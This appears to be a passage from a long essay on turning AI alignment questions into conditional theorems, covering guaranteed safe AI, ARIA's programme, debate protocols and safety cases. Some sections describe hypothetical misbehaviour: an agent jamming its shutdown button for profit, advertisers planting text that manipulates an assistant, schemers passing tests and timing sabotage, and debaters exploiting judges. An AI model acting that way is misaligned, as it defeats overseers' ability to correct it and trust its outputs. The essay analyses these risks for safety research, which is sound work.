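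Worst-case reasoning doesn't require probabilities, but its results depend heavily on which environments the designer includes in the set. If he omits the fourth, the agent may lose 10. If he includes every far-fetched environment, almost every action will have a disastrous worst case, and the agent will have little basis for choosing.

Infra-Bayesianism can soften this by combining sets using ordinary probabilities and by letting a hypothesis describe only part of an environment. For example, a designer might specify that a thermometer is never wrong by more than one degree and say nothing about the weather. The true environment then only has to fit one such partial description. This assumption is much weaker than realizability, but it plays the same role as an adversary class.

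Aryal and colleagues also consider environments that respond to the agent's policy, its overall rule for choosing actions. For instance, human drivers may learn how a self-driving car behaves and anticipate it. Such an environment is more like an opponent who knows the theorem than a natural force. They built what they describe as the first proof-of-concept infra-Bayesian learning agent, for simple problems with finitely many possible outcomes. In an environment with unknown probabilities, it fell short of the best policy by less in the worst case than standard agents did.

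### When a broad class needs no list

One could argue from cryptography that these difficulties come from defining the classes of adversaries too narrowly. A theorem about all efficient algorithms doesn't need a list of attacks, because that class already includes attacks nobody has invented.

A theorem can cover unknown adversaries when the attacker's success is exactly defined, the formal model includes everything the attacker can see or do, and success would require something that is impossible or that people have good reason to think is hard. Developers can sometimes meet these conditions. Suppose an assistant has no access to customers' passwords, and a separate program compares a typed password with the stored one. If the program returns only "yes" or "no" and locks the account after three wrong attempts, no prompt can make the assistant reveal more than those answers do. This holds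 for every user, even one with unlimited computing power, as long as the model includes every way for the assistant to reach the passwords. It is easy to leave out a route of attack, as happened with the security proof for WPA2.

This approach can't yet be applied to the question "can anybody talk this assistant into giving dangerous advice?", because success is hard to define exactly and nobody has linked it to a computationally hard problem. Cullen and colleagues note that attackers typically find adversarial examples with the same kind of step-by-step search that developers use in training. A theorem that no efficient algorithm can find such examples would be false, because some do.

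Computational hardness may also keep overseers from finding a model's hidden aims. Winer writes that most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble any program, including a neural network, so that no efficient observer can learn more from the scrambled code than how the program behaves. If a model's weights were scrambled this way, overseers with limited computing power could learn no more about its aims from the weights than from its behavior. ARC therefore plans to watch the network during training and record each new structure as it forms.

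## Conditional theorems: writing assumptions as premises

Cryptographers write the hardness of factoring into their security proofs as a premise. Alignment researchers can do the same with assumptions about training or attackers, and then look for evidence that those assumptions are true.

### The parts of a conditional theorem

Suppose a travel company wants to limit how often its AI assistant manipulates customers. The assistant writes n replies a day, and a panel of reviewers approves or blocks each one before the customer sees it. A conditional theorem about this arrangement has several parts:

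- Definitions fix what counts as a reply, an approval and a day.
- Mathematical hypotheses restrict the numbers. Here n is a whole number, and p and q lie between 0 and 1.
- An uninterpreted predicate, M, is true of some replies and false of others. The company reads M as "is manipulative", but the theorem doesn't define it.
- Empirical premises are assumptions that only observation can support. One is that each reply has a chance of at most p of being manipulative. Another is that the panel approves a manipulative reply with a probability of at most q.
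- The conclusion is that the chance of any manipulative reply reaching a customer that day is at most n × p × q.

The proof is short. A manipulative reply reaches a customer only if the assistant writes it and the panel approves it, which has a chance of at most p × q. The chance that at least one of n events happens is never more than the sum of their chances, whether or not they are independent, so the bound is n × p × q. If n is 1,000, p is one in 1,000 and q is one in 100, the bound is 1%.

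The theorem leaves room for each of the things that make alignment questions hard to state:

| Difficulty | In the theorem | Left for people to do |
|---|---|---|
| How much manipulation is acceptable? | a parameter t, with the hypothesis n × p × q ≤ t | choose t |
| What counts as manipulation? | the uninterpreted predicate M | judge replies |
| What did training produce? | the premise about p | measure p |
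| What might a hostile advertiser try? | a stated class of advertisers | check that real advertisers belong to it |

The advertisers in the last row plant text on web pages that the assistant reads. The theorem might cover any advertiser who can write anything on up to 20 such pages but can't see the panel's verdicts. The premises about p and q would then have to hold against every advertiser in that class, which is much harder to establish than an average over ordinary days. An advertiser who could see the verdicts might learn which manipulative replies the panel misses. If q rose to 1 as a result, the bound would be 1,000 × 1/1,000 × 1 = 1, which is trivial for a probability.

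Because the theorem does not define M, it is true whatever M means. Two people who disagree about whether flattery is manipulative can use the same proof with different measurements, as long as each keeps to one meaning throughout. If the company's staff measure p by counting lies and q by counting every reply that customers would resent, using both numbers in the same calculation is a mistake that Lean can't detect.

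### Good character and the British Nationality Act

Lawyers and programmers have used this division of labour for decades. In 1983 researchers at Imperial College London wrote a large part of the British Nationality Act as a logic program, a set of "if–then" rules from which a computer draws conclusions. They published an account of it in 1986. One rule says roughly that a child born in the United Kingdom after the Act came into force is a citizen if either parent was a citizen or settled there at the time. Such a rule depends mainly on places and dates.

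Other rules depend on whether somebody is of good character, has a reasonable excuse or knows enough English. The Act does not define these terms, and the researchers did not try to. COHUBICOL, a research project on law and computing, describes how they set the vague concepts aside and had the user confirm whether they applied. *The Technical Contribution of Marek Sergot* calls this method "query-the-user". When the program reaches "good character", it prompts the official for an answer and treats that answer as given. A stricter official may answer differently and get the opposite result from the same rules, but the program can show which answer the decision depended on.

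This worked well because the vague terms occur only at the lowest level, beneath many exact rules. If a program's only rule were "deploy the assistant if it is aligned", somebody would still have to tell the program whether the assistant is aligned, so the rule would contribute nothing.

The program also treated anything it could not show to be true as false, a premise that a user could easily miss. Programmers call this convention negation as failure. According to COHUBICOL, the researchers thought it acceptable because legislation often lists every case in which a term applies. But if nobody has entered a father's citizenship, the program may conclude that he was not a citizen and that his daughter isn't one either. Its answer is reliable only if the records are complete. Lean doesn't use this convention, so an author who wants to assume complete records has to write that assumption down.

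### Premises worth having

Lean will accept any premise, including one that assumes everything the author wanted to prove. Here is a bad example:

1. Definition: a training process is trustworthy if no model it produces ever manipulates anybody.
2. Premise: our training process is trustworthy.
3. Conclusion: our model never manipulates anybody.

The proof is valid and takes one line. But the premise covers every model the process could produce, so anyone who doubted the conclusion has even more reason to doubt the premise.

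To be useful, each premise should therefore be weaker than the conclusion, even though the premises of a valid argument together imply it. But this is not enough. Suppose the company assumes that any model that passes its honesty exam never manipulates anybody, and that its model has passed. Neither premise alone implies the conclusion, but the first assumes everything that was in dispute. So the author should also ask whether evidence for each premise would be easier to get than evidence for the conclusion.

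The travel company does well on this test. Its staff could be 95% confident that p is at most one in 1,000 after examining about 3,000 replies and finding none that are manipulative. For q, they could show the panel about 300 replies known to be manipulative and check that it blocks them all. Without the theorem, they would need about 300,000 replies without a failure to establish the combined rate of one in 100,000 directly.

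The company can also run both tests before it deploys the assistant, whereas nobody could safely test in advance the premise that a system would not seize control of its developer's computers.

Premises must also be consistent with one another, and two of Agarwal's were not. Suppose one premise is that ten reviewers each spend at least a minute on each reply they review, and another is that together they review 1,000 replies an hour. Ten people can review at most 600, so no real panel satisfies both premises, and the theorem applies to nothing. A prover can check for consistency by deriving a contradiction or by finding an imaginary situation in which all the premises are true. Nitpick found such a situation for Gewirth's moral argument, which shows only that its premises could be true together.

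Finally, people should be able to notice when a premise stops being true. If the assistant starts to write more manipulative replies, the panel will block more of them, and the company will see p rising. A rise in q is harder to notice, because a manipulative reply approved by mistake looks like any other approved reply. The company could keep planting known manipulative replies among the real ones, as airports do with images of weapons, but this only measures how well the panel recognises the kinds of manipulation people thought to plant.

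*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes building such checks into the system itself. For example, a self-driving car would monitor whether the assumptions about its surroundings still held and hand over to a backup controller if they did not. The backup would have a smaller safety specification and rely on weaker assumptions. It would have to bring the car to a safe stop, because switching off the controller on a motorway would be dangerous. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that learn a model of their environment and can check it as they act. It cites existing methods for measuring how far a simplified model departs from the original, which an agent could use while running to test the assumption that its model is accurate enough.

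### How much of the risk comes from the premises

Suppose somebody has proved that a system causes a disaster with a probability of at most one in a million if three premises hold. An assessor gives the premises probabilities of 0.95, 0.9 and 0.9. If they are independent, the chance that all three hold is

0.95 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.77.

The theorem gives no bound for the remaining 0.23, so the assessor has to allow for the possibility that a disaster is then certain. The overall bound is

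0.77 × 0.000001 + 0.23 ≈ 0.23.

Without assuming that the premises are independent, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 0.05 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.25, so the bound rises to about 0.25. Either way, almost all of the bound comes from the premises. A stronger theorem, with a limit of one in a billion, would lower the bound by less than one in a million. Evidence that raised one premise's probability from 0.9 to 0.99 would lower it from 0.23 to 0.15 if the premises are independent.

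These numbers are upper limits, and the real risk may be much smaller. If a false premise led to disaster only one time in ten, the risk would be about 2.3%. But that one-in-ten figure would need evidence from outside the theorem.

The proof is still useful because without it, the assessor would also have to consider whether the conclusion follows from the premises. If she gave an informal argument an independent 80% chance of being valid, the bound would be 1 − 0.77 × 0.8, or about 0.38. A machine-checked proof removes nearly all of that extra doubt, and a better prover can't reduce the remaining doubt.

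A participant in an online discussion of formal methods proposed comparing approaches to alignment in a table, with a row for each approach and a column for each assumption. One column might be a precise version of "a model trained only to predict text does not behave strategically". Researchers would rank the approaches by how well grounded their assumptions are, and make progress by replacing broad assumptions with better-supported ones.

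Such a table would show when several approaches depend on the same assumption and could therefore fail together, which is hard to notice when each has its own paper. Counting the marks in a row would be misleading, though, because anyone can join two assumptions with "and" and call them one. The ranking would need probabilities, and people would disagree about those. Another participant, who was sceptical of formal methods, pointed out that these methods do not test an assumption once it is a premise. The table would at least help people find the assumptions and question them.

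### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, have the most ambitious plan for conditional theorems about AI. They propose a family of approaches, which they call guaranteed safe AI, with three components. The world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. The safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a proof, or at least a reliable numerical bound, that the system meets the specification if the world behaves as the model allows.

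In the formal version, a policy π chooses actions based on everything the system has observed and done so far. The world model m maps a state of the world and an action to a set of probability distributions over what happens next. The specification ψ assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of policy and world model. For a delivery robot, ψ(π, m) could be the probability that it injures nobody in a year. The verifier computes or estimates this number, and the system qualifies if the result lies in a permitted range. Dalrymple and colleagues think society should ideally choose this range by collective deliberation. The range is a parameter, and the world model is in effect one very large empirical premise.

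The world model gives a set of distributions because some things, such as human behaviour, are too complicated to predict accurately with a model that people can understand. A designer can list the ways a pedestrian might move without saying how likely each one is, and the verifier must show that the robot is safe in every case. If the list includes pedestrians throwing themselves under the wheels, the verifier probably can't show this for any robot that moves.

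The specification can contain uninterpreted predicates too. At one level of Dalrymple and colleagues' scale, the specification is written in logic but uses trained neural networks to determine when human concepts apply. A network takes the place of the official who judged "good character". This adds the premise that the network applies "harm" as people would. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a measure which normally tracks harm may stop doing so once a system optimises for it. An AI system that searches through thousands of plans for one the network classifies as harmless may find one of the network's mistakes, and can do so much more easily than applicants for citizenship can find an official's.

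An obvious objection is that the world is too complicated for any such model. Dalrymple and colleagues have three answers. The first is that the guarantee can take account of errors in the model. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a policy that is safe according to the model is safe in reality for n steps with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)^n.

Suppose a system takes one step a second and ε is one in a million. The guarantee is about 92% after a day, or 86,400 steps, and about 7% after 30 days. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving a system for a limited period and verifying it again before it continues. Shorter periods make each proof easier, but 30 one-day guarantees of 92% still combine to about 7%, unless somebody uses the breaks to find and correct errors in the model.

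Their second answer is that if AI systems can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, then it must be possible to model the world accurately enough to keep them safe. This argument is weaker than it looks, because an AI system needs to find only one way to cause harm, while a guarantee of safety has to rule out all of them. The AI system's knowledge might also be in a form that nobody can read.

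The third answer is better because any strategy for making AI safe depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit. In other safety-critical industries, developers must state the assumptions behind their risk estimates so that regulators can challenge them, and Dalrymple and colleagues want the same for AI.

### Whether the problem has only moved

Critics of guaranteed safe AI object that proofs apply to systems of symbols and never directly to the physical world. One critic cites the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used formal verification to show that its software was free of certain bugs, but they did not prove that the rover would land. Mars missions have failed about half the time, and according to one analysis software accounts for about a fifth of that risk. Perfect software would therefore reduce the failure rate from about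 50% to about 40%.

The critic thinks the models are a bigger obstacle than the proofs. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single, very simple cell, which was near the limit of what was then possible. A human body has some 36 trillion cells, most of them more complicated, and a virus may take years to do its damage. A simulation would also need data about its starting point. When scientists mapped about a millionth of a human brain, the map took up 1.4 petabytes, so a whole brain would take about a million times as much. AI systems are already helping with proofs, but the critic sees much less sign that they will soon supply such models or data.

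Even a perfect proof about a machine does not show that a particular physical machine matches the one in the proof. Somebody would have to inspect its circuits for defects and hidden changes, which a user can't do for a chatbot on a distant server.

Hatfield-Dodds (2024) makes a similar charge in *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He maintains a popular software testing tool and likes formal verification, but thinks some of its advocates claim too much. He argues that proving a system safe relative to a world model only moves the problem, because the developer must still convince people that the model matches the world. He would rather the developer spent the time on threat modelling, which means asking what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't be a problem. He also doubts that anyone can verify the systems themselves, because even a small language model has billions of weights, far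 more than the tools can usefully handle. Proofs that treat the language model's rounded numbers as exact may also be irrelevant to the real program.

Defenders of guaranteed safe AI reply that critics have attacked the hardest version of the idea. A DNA synthesis machine, for example, can compare each order with a list of forbidden sequences, such as those for smallpox, and a prover can check that the machine never makes anything on the list without simulating a human body. Dalrymple and colleagues mention a machine that can't make certain pathogens, along with computers that nobody can log into without the right credentials and AI chips that stop working outside a permitted area or after a set time. But the harder example that critics attack also comes from the same paper, which describes an AI "bioengineering agent" that would verify that any given sequence's risk of harmful applications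 stays below a bound.

The narrow version leaves out a lot. A new pathogen may not be on the list, and a customer might order harmless-looking pieces and join them together. The premises must rule out these possibilities, but people can at least examine each premise separately.

For hardware, the reply is to extend the proofs to the physics of the chips. Attackers have broken into verified systems by exploiting physical behaviour that the proofs had left out. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro to build larger systems from simple sensors, memory and processors that reveal any tampering and come with proofs based on physics. The proofs would still need the premise that a particular chip matches its description, but checking a chip for tampering may be easier than finding out what a DNA sequence does to people.

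Hatfield-Dodds is right that the problem has moved, as it does in every conditional theorem. Moving it is worthwhile if the premises are easier to investigate than the conclusion. They are for the computer that requires a password, but the premises of a proof that any given DNA sequence is harmless are about as hard to establish as the conclusion. In the password case, neither the proof nor threat modelling can replace the other, because whoever states an attacker's abilities as a premise must first have thought about them.

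### Safeguarded AI after its change of plan

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million British government programme set up by David Dalrymple and run by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple (2023) wrote in *Mathematics for Safe AI* that people would eventually be able to build models that "comprehensively capture the physical phenomena and social affordances that underpin human flourishing". The programme was meant to show that AI could be useful under mathematical guarantees, and so to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies what it does.

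The programme has since become much narrower. ARIA had planned to pay a team to train specialised AI systems for the work. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, now the programme's technical adviser, explained that AI models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought ordinary models would soon have many of the necessary skills. Nora Ammann, now the programme's director, adds in its revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely. ARIA moved £18 million from training AI systems to building tools for formal modelling and proof.

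ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme now concentrates on cybersecurity, according to its website. ARIA has dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems, though the first round will run to its end. It is spending £22 million on eight projects to prove that widely used software and hardware is secure, including software for containing AI agents. The programme is due to end in 2027.

These changes don't show that the original plan was impossible. ARIA made them because of the speed of AI progress and the politics, and Ammann still hopes to extend the tools to power grids and medical devices. But the programme has moved towards the kind of target its critics considered realistic, and nobody has yet produced the comprehensive world models proposed in 2023.

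Cybersecurity suits conditional theorems because the rules of a computer are largely human-made. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the call for these projects, argues that if a system's designers fully specify its behaviour and prove that it meets the specification, an attacker who can only send it data has nothing to exploit. Until recently, such proofs took too much work for most uses. Verifying seL4, the small core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code. In a recent benchmark cited in the call, AI models wrote a program and proved that it met a given specification for 82% of tasks in one programming language, but only 27% in Lean.

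The call explicitly excludes phishing, badly configured systems, tampering by suppliers and physical eavesdropping on hardware. It estimates that the kinds of attack it covers account for 30 to 40% of the cost of cyberattacks, so most of the cost comes from things the theorems will assume away. It also warns that a specification may be incomplete and that a model of the attacker may omit real attacks. The projects therefore work in eight-week cycles. A team spends six weeks building and verifying a component, and then an independent group spends a week trying to break it. In the last week, the team studies the results and chooses its next target. If the attackers succeed, they have probably found a false premise or a gap in the specification, which more work on the proof would not have revealed.

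Ammann expects trust to concentrate in specifications and assumptions as AI systems take over the search for proofs. Part of the programme therefore aims to help people write and audit these, for example by showing them unexpected cases that a specification allows. Another part concerns how the people affected should decide what level of risk is acceptable. If it succeeds, they will have a better way to choose this parameter, but they will still have to choose it.

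### Safety cases

A developer doesn't have to put everything into one theorem. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used them, and AI researchers are now debating how to write them for the most capable models.

A safety case for the travel assistant could include the theorem about n × p × q, but it would also need the 3,000 test replies and the 300 planted ones, an argument that the test customers resemble real ones, and a reason for the chosen value of t. The kernel can check only the theorem. People have to judge the rest, including whether the evidence is strong enough, much as METR's reviewers did with Anthropic's *Risk Report*. Dalrymple and colleagues also want developers to present a safety case, which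 can rest on experiments as well as theory, but they insist that it end in a quantitative guarantee.

Unlike a theorem, a safety case can include evidence about what happens when a premise is false. In the example with three premises, the bound on the risk was 0.23 because the assessor had to assume disaster whenever a premise failed. Suppose tests show that a backup system prevents 99 out of 100 of these disasters. The bound then falls to about 0.002, as long as whatever made the premise false does not also disable the backup. For example, a fire that starts in the wiring can cut the power to a smoke alarm that runs on the mains.

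A drawback of the looser form is that an author can leave out an assumption in a long informal argument without anyone noticing, whereas the kernel will reject a proof that uses a premise missing from the statement. A regulator also needs to know that both the proof and the tests concern the system people are using, which Ammann lists among the programme's open problems. If the travel company updates its assistant a week after the regulator approves it, the kernel will still accept the proof, but somebody has to measure p again.

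## Which alignment questions can be reduced to conditional theorems

The theorem about the travel assistant started as a loose question about how often the assistant would manipulate customers. Most of the work went into deciding what to do with each loose word. The same steps work for other alignment questions:

1. Write the question as a single sentence.
2. Mark every term that has no mathematical definition.
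3. Give each marked term a place in the theorem. If it concerns how much people should accept, make it a parameter. If people will have to judge cases, make it an uninterpreted predicate. If it describes how a system or a person will behave, write an empirical premise. If it refers to opponents, define an adversary class.
4. State the theorem and prove it.
5. List what people must still measure or judge before they can use the conclusion.

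The procedure is no help with "Is this model safe?", because that question has no structure besides the word that causes the trouble.

Current models are unreliable at a task similar to the marking, though it would be convenient to let an AI system do it. In *Not Self-Decidable* (2026), language models labelled predicates by whether a verifier could check them, then labelled them again after the predicates were reworded without changing their meaning. One of Anthropic's Opus models changed its label for 33% of the contested predicates, compared with 5% of those on which all the models had agreed. For GPT-4o the figures were 44% and 7%.

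### Does debate between two AI systems favour true answers?

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training AI systems by having two of them argue over a question while a person judges. They hoped a debater could expose a false argument by pointing to the step where it fails, so the judge would only have to understand that step.

To state as a theorem that debate favours true answers, one must define "true" and "favour". *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) treats human judgement as an oracle, a computer science term for a box that answers questions without showing how. It defines the true answer as whatever a fixed list of instructions would produce if the oracle answered every question that came up along the way. In one example, the question is whether caffeine helps students learn, and the instructions are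 to find the studies, leave out any with a clear methodological flaw, and run a standard analysis. The oracle decides whether a study has a clear flaw.

A debate favours true answers if it meets two conditions:

- Completeness: if the answer is yes, an honest debater arguing for yes wins with a probability of at least c, whatever its opponent does.
- Soundness: if the answer is no, a debater arguing for yes against an honest opponent wins with a probability of at most s, whatever it does.

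Here c is above one half and s is below it. The honest side needs little more computing power than carrying out the instructions would take, even if the dishonest side has unlimited computing power.

In the simplest debate protocol, one debater writes out all T steps of the work, the other names a step it says is wrong, and a human judge checks only that step, so the number of human judgements doesn't grow with T. If every step is right, no objection succeeds. If the final answer is wrong, some step must be wrong, and an honest opponent can find it by doing the work itself.

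Real judges disagree, so the paper also has a version in which the oracle's answers are random. A debater might claim that three-quarters of people would call a certain study flawed. If the opponent objects, a sample of people vote, and the debater wins if the share who agree is close enough to three-quarters. This version also assumes that the final answer is not too sensitive to the oracle. If each of the oracle's probabilities shifts by at most δ, the probability of a final "yes" must shift by less than K × δ. The theorem then gives c = 3/5 and s = 2/5, and repeating the debate widens the gap. The number of human judgements grows with K² but still doesn't depend on T. Even with K = 1, though, the published protocol samples the disputed step about 20 million times.

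Google DeepMind has published a Lean proof of this theorem, with somewhat different constants, so a machine has checked at least one result about overseeing AI. The proof does not establish that people judge well. The theorem represents human judgment as an oracle that can't be wrong, because "true" is defined as whatever follows from the oracle's answers. The paper leaves open what happens if people are mistaken about some set of questions.

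The theorem also requires a debater to write out an argument that people could, with enough patience, check in full. Debaters could avoid this by splitting a claim into parts and arguing about only one, but a dishonest debater can exploit the split with what researchers call an obfuscated argument. For example, a quick test can show that the product of two very large primes is not itself prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. A debater who says the number is prime can divide the possible factors into ten ranges and claim that each contains none. Both debaters know that at least one of the ten claims is false, but neither can tell which.

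*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that the opponent doesn't have to find the flaw. The prover, Alice, breaks her claim into subclaims, and the estimator, Bob, gives each one a probability. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether she thinks Bob's probability is too high or too low. They repeat this until a subclaim is simple enough for a person to judge. Alice gains only if she is right about the direction. If Bob spreads his doubt evenly over the ten ranges, she can't gain, because she doesn't know where the factors are either.

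This protocol depends on a property called stability. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being answered wrongly, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of being wrong, however the errors are correlated. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and Alice claims that a majority do. To overturn this, a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong, so ρ is 4. A proof with 100 steps that must all be right has a ρ of 100, because an error in any step invalidates it. The paper suggests that debaters might supply Lean proofs for mathematical subclaims and use debate for the rest.

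The main result assumes that Alice can answer every subclaim in her own argument and that the argument is stable. Each premise must hold on nearly all questions. If training reaches an approximate equilibrium, in which neither side can gain much by changing its strategy, Alice answers correctly with probability above 1 − 5ε. With ρ = 4 and arguments four levels deep, guaranteeing 95% accuracy requires each premise to hold on all but about one question in 100,000. When no stable argument exists, Alice loses even if she is right, which reduces the protocol's usefulness but not its safety.

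An earlier version of the paper defined stability through conditional probabilities, which led to an error in its main theorem. Three of the authors found the error, and the July 2026 version uses each subclaim's unconditional probability instead. Lean would have rejected the faulty proof, but people had to find the better definition.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) has since strengthened the result. Under its rules, Bob either shows that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors or picks a subclaim to pursue. If Alice says that two-thirds of the studies support the drug when at most half do, at least a quarter of the studies she counts as supportive are not, so Bob has at least a one-in-four chance of catching her by picking one of them at random. Honesty is then each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, and the guarantee holds for every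 question instead of on average. Over five levels with ρ = 4, Bob's chance of reaching a false subclaim may fall to about one in a thousand, so the debate has to run many times.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better while it treats human judgement as a black box. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) removes the second debater but still uses the oracle. Because the theorem leaves human judgement uninterpreted, it holds whatever people's judgements are like, but extending debate to less stable arguments requires an assumption about those judgements.

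### The premises of the debate safety case

A proof that honest debaters win does not show that training produces one. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what else a developer would have to establish. Their example is an AI agent that does research in a sealed data centre for perhaps 12 hours and sends back a paper, after which the developers reset the data centre. The developers have to defend four claims:

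- Training has taught the system to play the debate game about as well as possible.
- A system that plays this well is wrong only a small fraction of the time.
- Continued training during use keeps the error rate below ε.
- With that error rate, the system can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

The debate theorems support only the second claim, and only with help. The table lists the main premises.

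| Premise | Evidence |
|---|---|
| People make few systematic errors as judges | some experimental support |
| An AI stand-in for human judges is accurate enough | mixed results with weaker AI judges |
| The arguments that matter are stable | Buhl and colleagues leave this blank |
| Training reaches the best play for both sides | weak theoretical evidence |
| The debaters don't avoid strategies that training would reward | no reliable test yet |
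| A few errors can't do much harm | depends on the data centre's security |

The newest evidence about judges comes from experiments with 507 people in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). The judges chose between a true and a false statement about a little-known scientific or technical development, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after the debate, but did not rise when a single AI system argued for one side. Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions, but the increase was not statistically significant.

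Debate helped these judges, but they were right only 58% of the time, which is far from an oracle. Weighted voting among several judges did better, at 65.3%. Repeating a debate removes random errors but not misconceptions that the judges share. The experiment also tests the premise only indirectly, because the judges read whole debates instead of ruling on one small subclaim at the end of a long argument.

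The results for weaker AI judges were less encouraging. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. In the earlier studies that Carro and colleagues review, debate helped when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge, but otherwise did not reliably do better than asking the judge directly. One team found that training with debate reduced reward hacking, and another found that debaters learned to exploit an AI judge's mistakes.

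Buhl and colleagues say that their argument is not strong with current techniques. Feakins and colleagues criticise alignment safety cases in general because researchers write them to justify a finished system, while other industries use them from the design stage onwards.

### Can a useful agent accept shutdown?

The philosopher Elliott Thornley turns "useful" and "accept" into conditions on an agent's preferences. In *The Shutdown Problem* (2024), he proves three theorems which show, roughly, that an agent whose preferences satisfy some seemingly harmless conditions will often try to cause or prevent its shutdown button being pressed, even if it has to give up something it values to do so. The more patient the agent is, the more it will give up.

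A small example shows the central difficulty. An agent runs a shop, and there are three possible outcomes:

- S: somebody shuts it down after one day.
- L: it runs for two days and makes £200.
- L+: it runs for two days and makes £210.

A useful agent prefers L+ to L. Its owner would like it not to care about being shut down, so she tries to make it indifferent between S and L, and between S and L+. If the agent's preferences are transitive, these two indifferences imply that it is also indifferent between L and L+, which contradicts its preference for L+. So it can't be indifferent in both cases. If its preferences are also complete, meaning that for any two outcomes it either prefers one or is indifferent, then it must have a preference between S and at least one of L and L+. That gives it a reason to interfere with the button in some situation.

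Thornley proposes giving up completeness. His agent has preferences only between outcomes of the same length. It prefers L+ to L but has no preference between S and either of them, and an extra £10 doesn't create a preference. In later work he proves that, given some further conditions, such an agent ignores the probability of each length when it chooses.

Suppose the shop agent will make £100 if somebody shuts it down after one day and £200 if it runs for two, and that both are equally likely. For £10 it can jam the shutdown button, which lowers the chance of an early shutdown to 1%. An ordinary profit-maximiser jams the button, because that raises its average profit from £150 to £189. Thornley's agent compares only runs of the same length. Jamming the button costs it £10 whether it runs for one day or two, so it leaves the button alone. If jamming were free, this comparison would not rule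 it out.

Nobody can write preferences directly into a neural network, so the theorems rely on the large assumption that training can produce the preferences they require. Thornley and colleagues have trained small agents in simple grid worlds with a reward that shrinks if the agent keeps choosing runs of the same length. The agents learned to vary the length of their runs and to pursue their goal well at each length. Whether this works for a large model, and whether the preferences would survive further training, are still empirical questions. People must also decide whether pausing an agent for an hour or replacing it with a retrained copy counts as shutdown, because the theorems apply only to what has been defined as the end of a run.

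### Will an assistant manipulate its users?

A theorem can show that an assistant has nothing to gain from one kind of influence. Suppose a company rewards a news assistant for the minutes people spend reading. If the assistant shows a reader article A, she reads for 30 minutes today and 30 tomorrow. If it shows her article B, she reads for only 25 minutes today, but the article makes her anxious, so she comes back for 60 tomorrow. Article B leads to 85 minutes of reading and article A to 60, so the assistant gets more reward by making her anxious.

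The company could instead reward today's minutes plus a forecast of tomorrow's, based on a record of the reader's tastes from before the assistant chose. The forecast is 30 minutes whichever article she reads, so A still earns 60 but B now earns 55. In general, if the reward depends only on today's minutes and the old record, the assistant can't increase it by changing her future tastes. The proof is immediate, because her future tastes don't appear in the formula.

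The company wants to know whether the assistant manipulates people, which requires a further premise, such as "an assistant with nothing to gain from changing people's tastes will not manipulate them". This premise may be false. The assistant might still choose alarming articles out of a habit it learned elsewhere, or make a reader feel guilty about logging off, which keeps her logged in longer today without changing her tastes.

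The theorem is useful because it removes one known reason to manipulate people. But someone still has to decide whether the remaining cases are manipulation, and those are the cases people disagree about.

### Will a model trained this way scheme?

Let s be the probability that training produces a schemer. Suppose researchers then run a test that every other model passes and that a schemer passes with probability m. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a model which passes is a schemer is

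s × m / (s × m + 1 − s).

If s is 10% and m is 50%, the answer is about 5%. But a capable schemer will try to pass, and if it always succeeds, m is 100% and the formula reduces to s. The theorem's conclusion then just repeats its premise about training, which is the premise in dispute in the debate over the counting argument.

Buhl and colleagues try to find a better premise without defining scheming. They ask whether a model is passing up reward during training by never trying certain strategies. For example, a debater might avoid a good counterargument to keep people from learning about it. If the model isn't passing up reward, and the debate rewards correct answers, training should push it towards correct answers whatever its aims are.

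One proposed test is to freeze one debater and keep training its opponent. If the frozen debater's reward doesn't fall much, it was probably already using its best strategies. Buhl and colleagues say they don't yet know how to get a reliable guarantee, which they call a major gap. Still, their premise describes something researchers can look for in a training run, which is an improvement on an estimate of s.

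Even with such a guarantee, some errors remain. The UK AI Security Institute points out in its alignment research agenda that learning theory treats these errors as random, while an advanced model might choose where to make them. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 decisions in a run, on average one of them is bad, and sabotage takes five bad decisions. If the errors are independent, the chance of five or more in a run is about 0.4%. But a model could make no bad decisions in four runs out of five and five bad decisions in the other. Its average error rate would be the same, but the chance of sabotage in any given run would be 20%. To use the lower figure, the developer has to assume that the model doesn't concentrate its errors in a few runs, which is close to assuming that it isn't scheming.

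### How much risk is acceptable?

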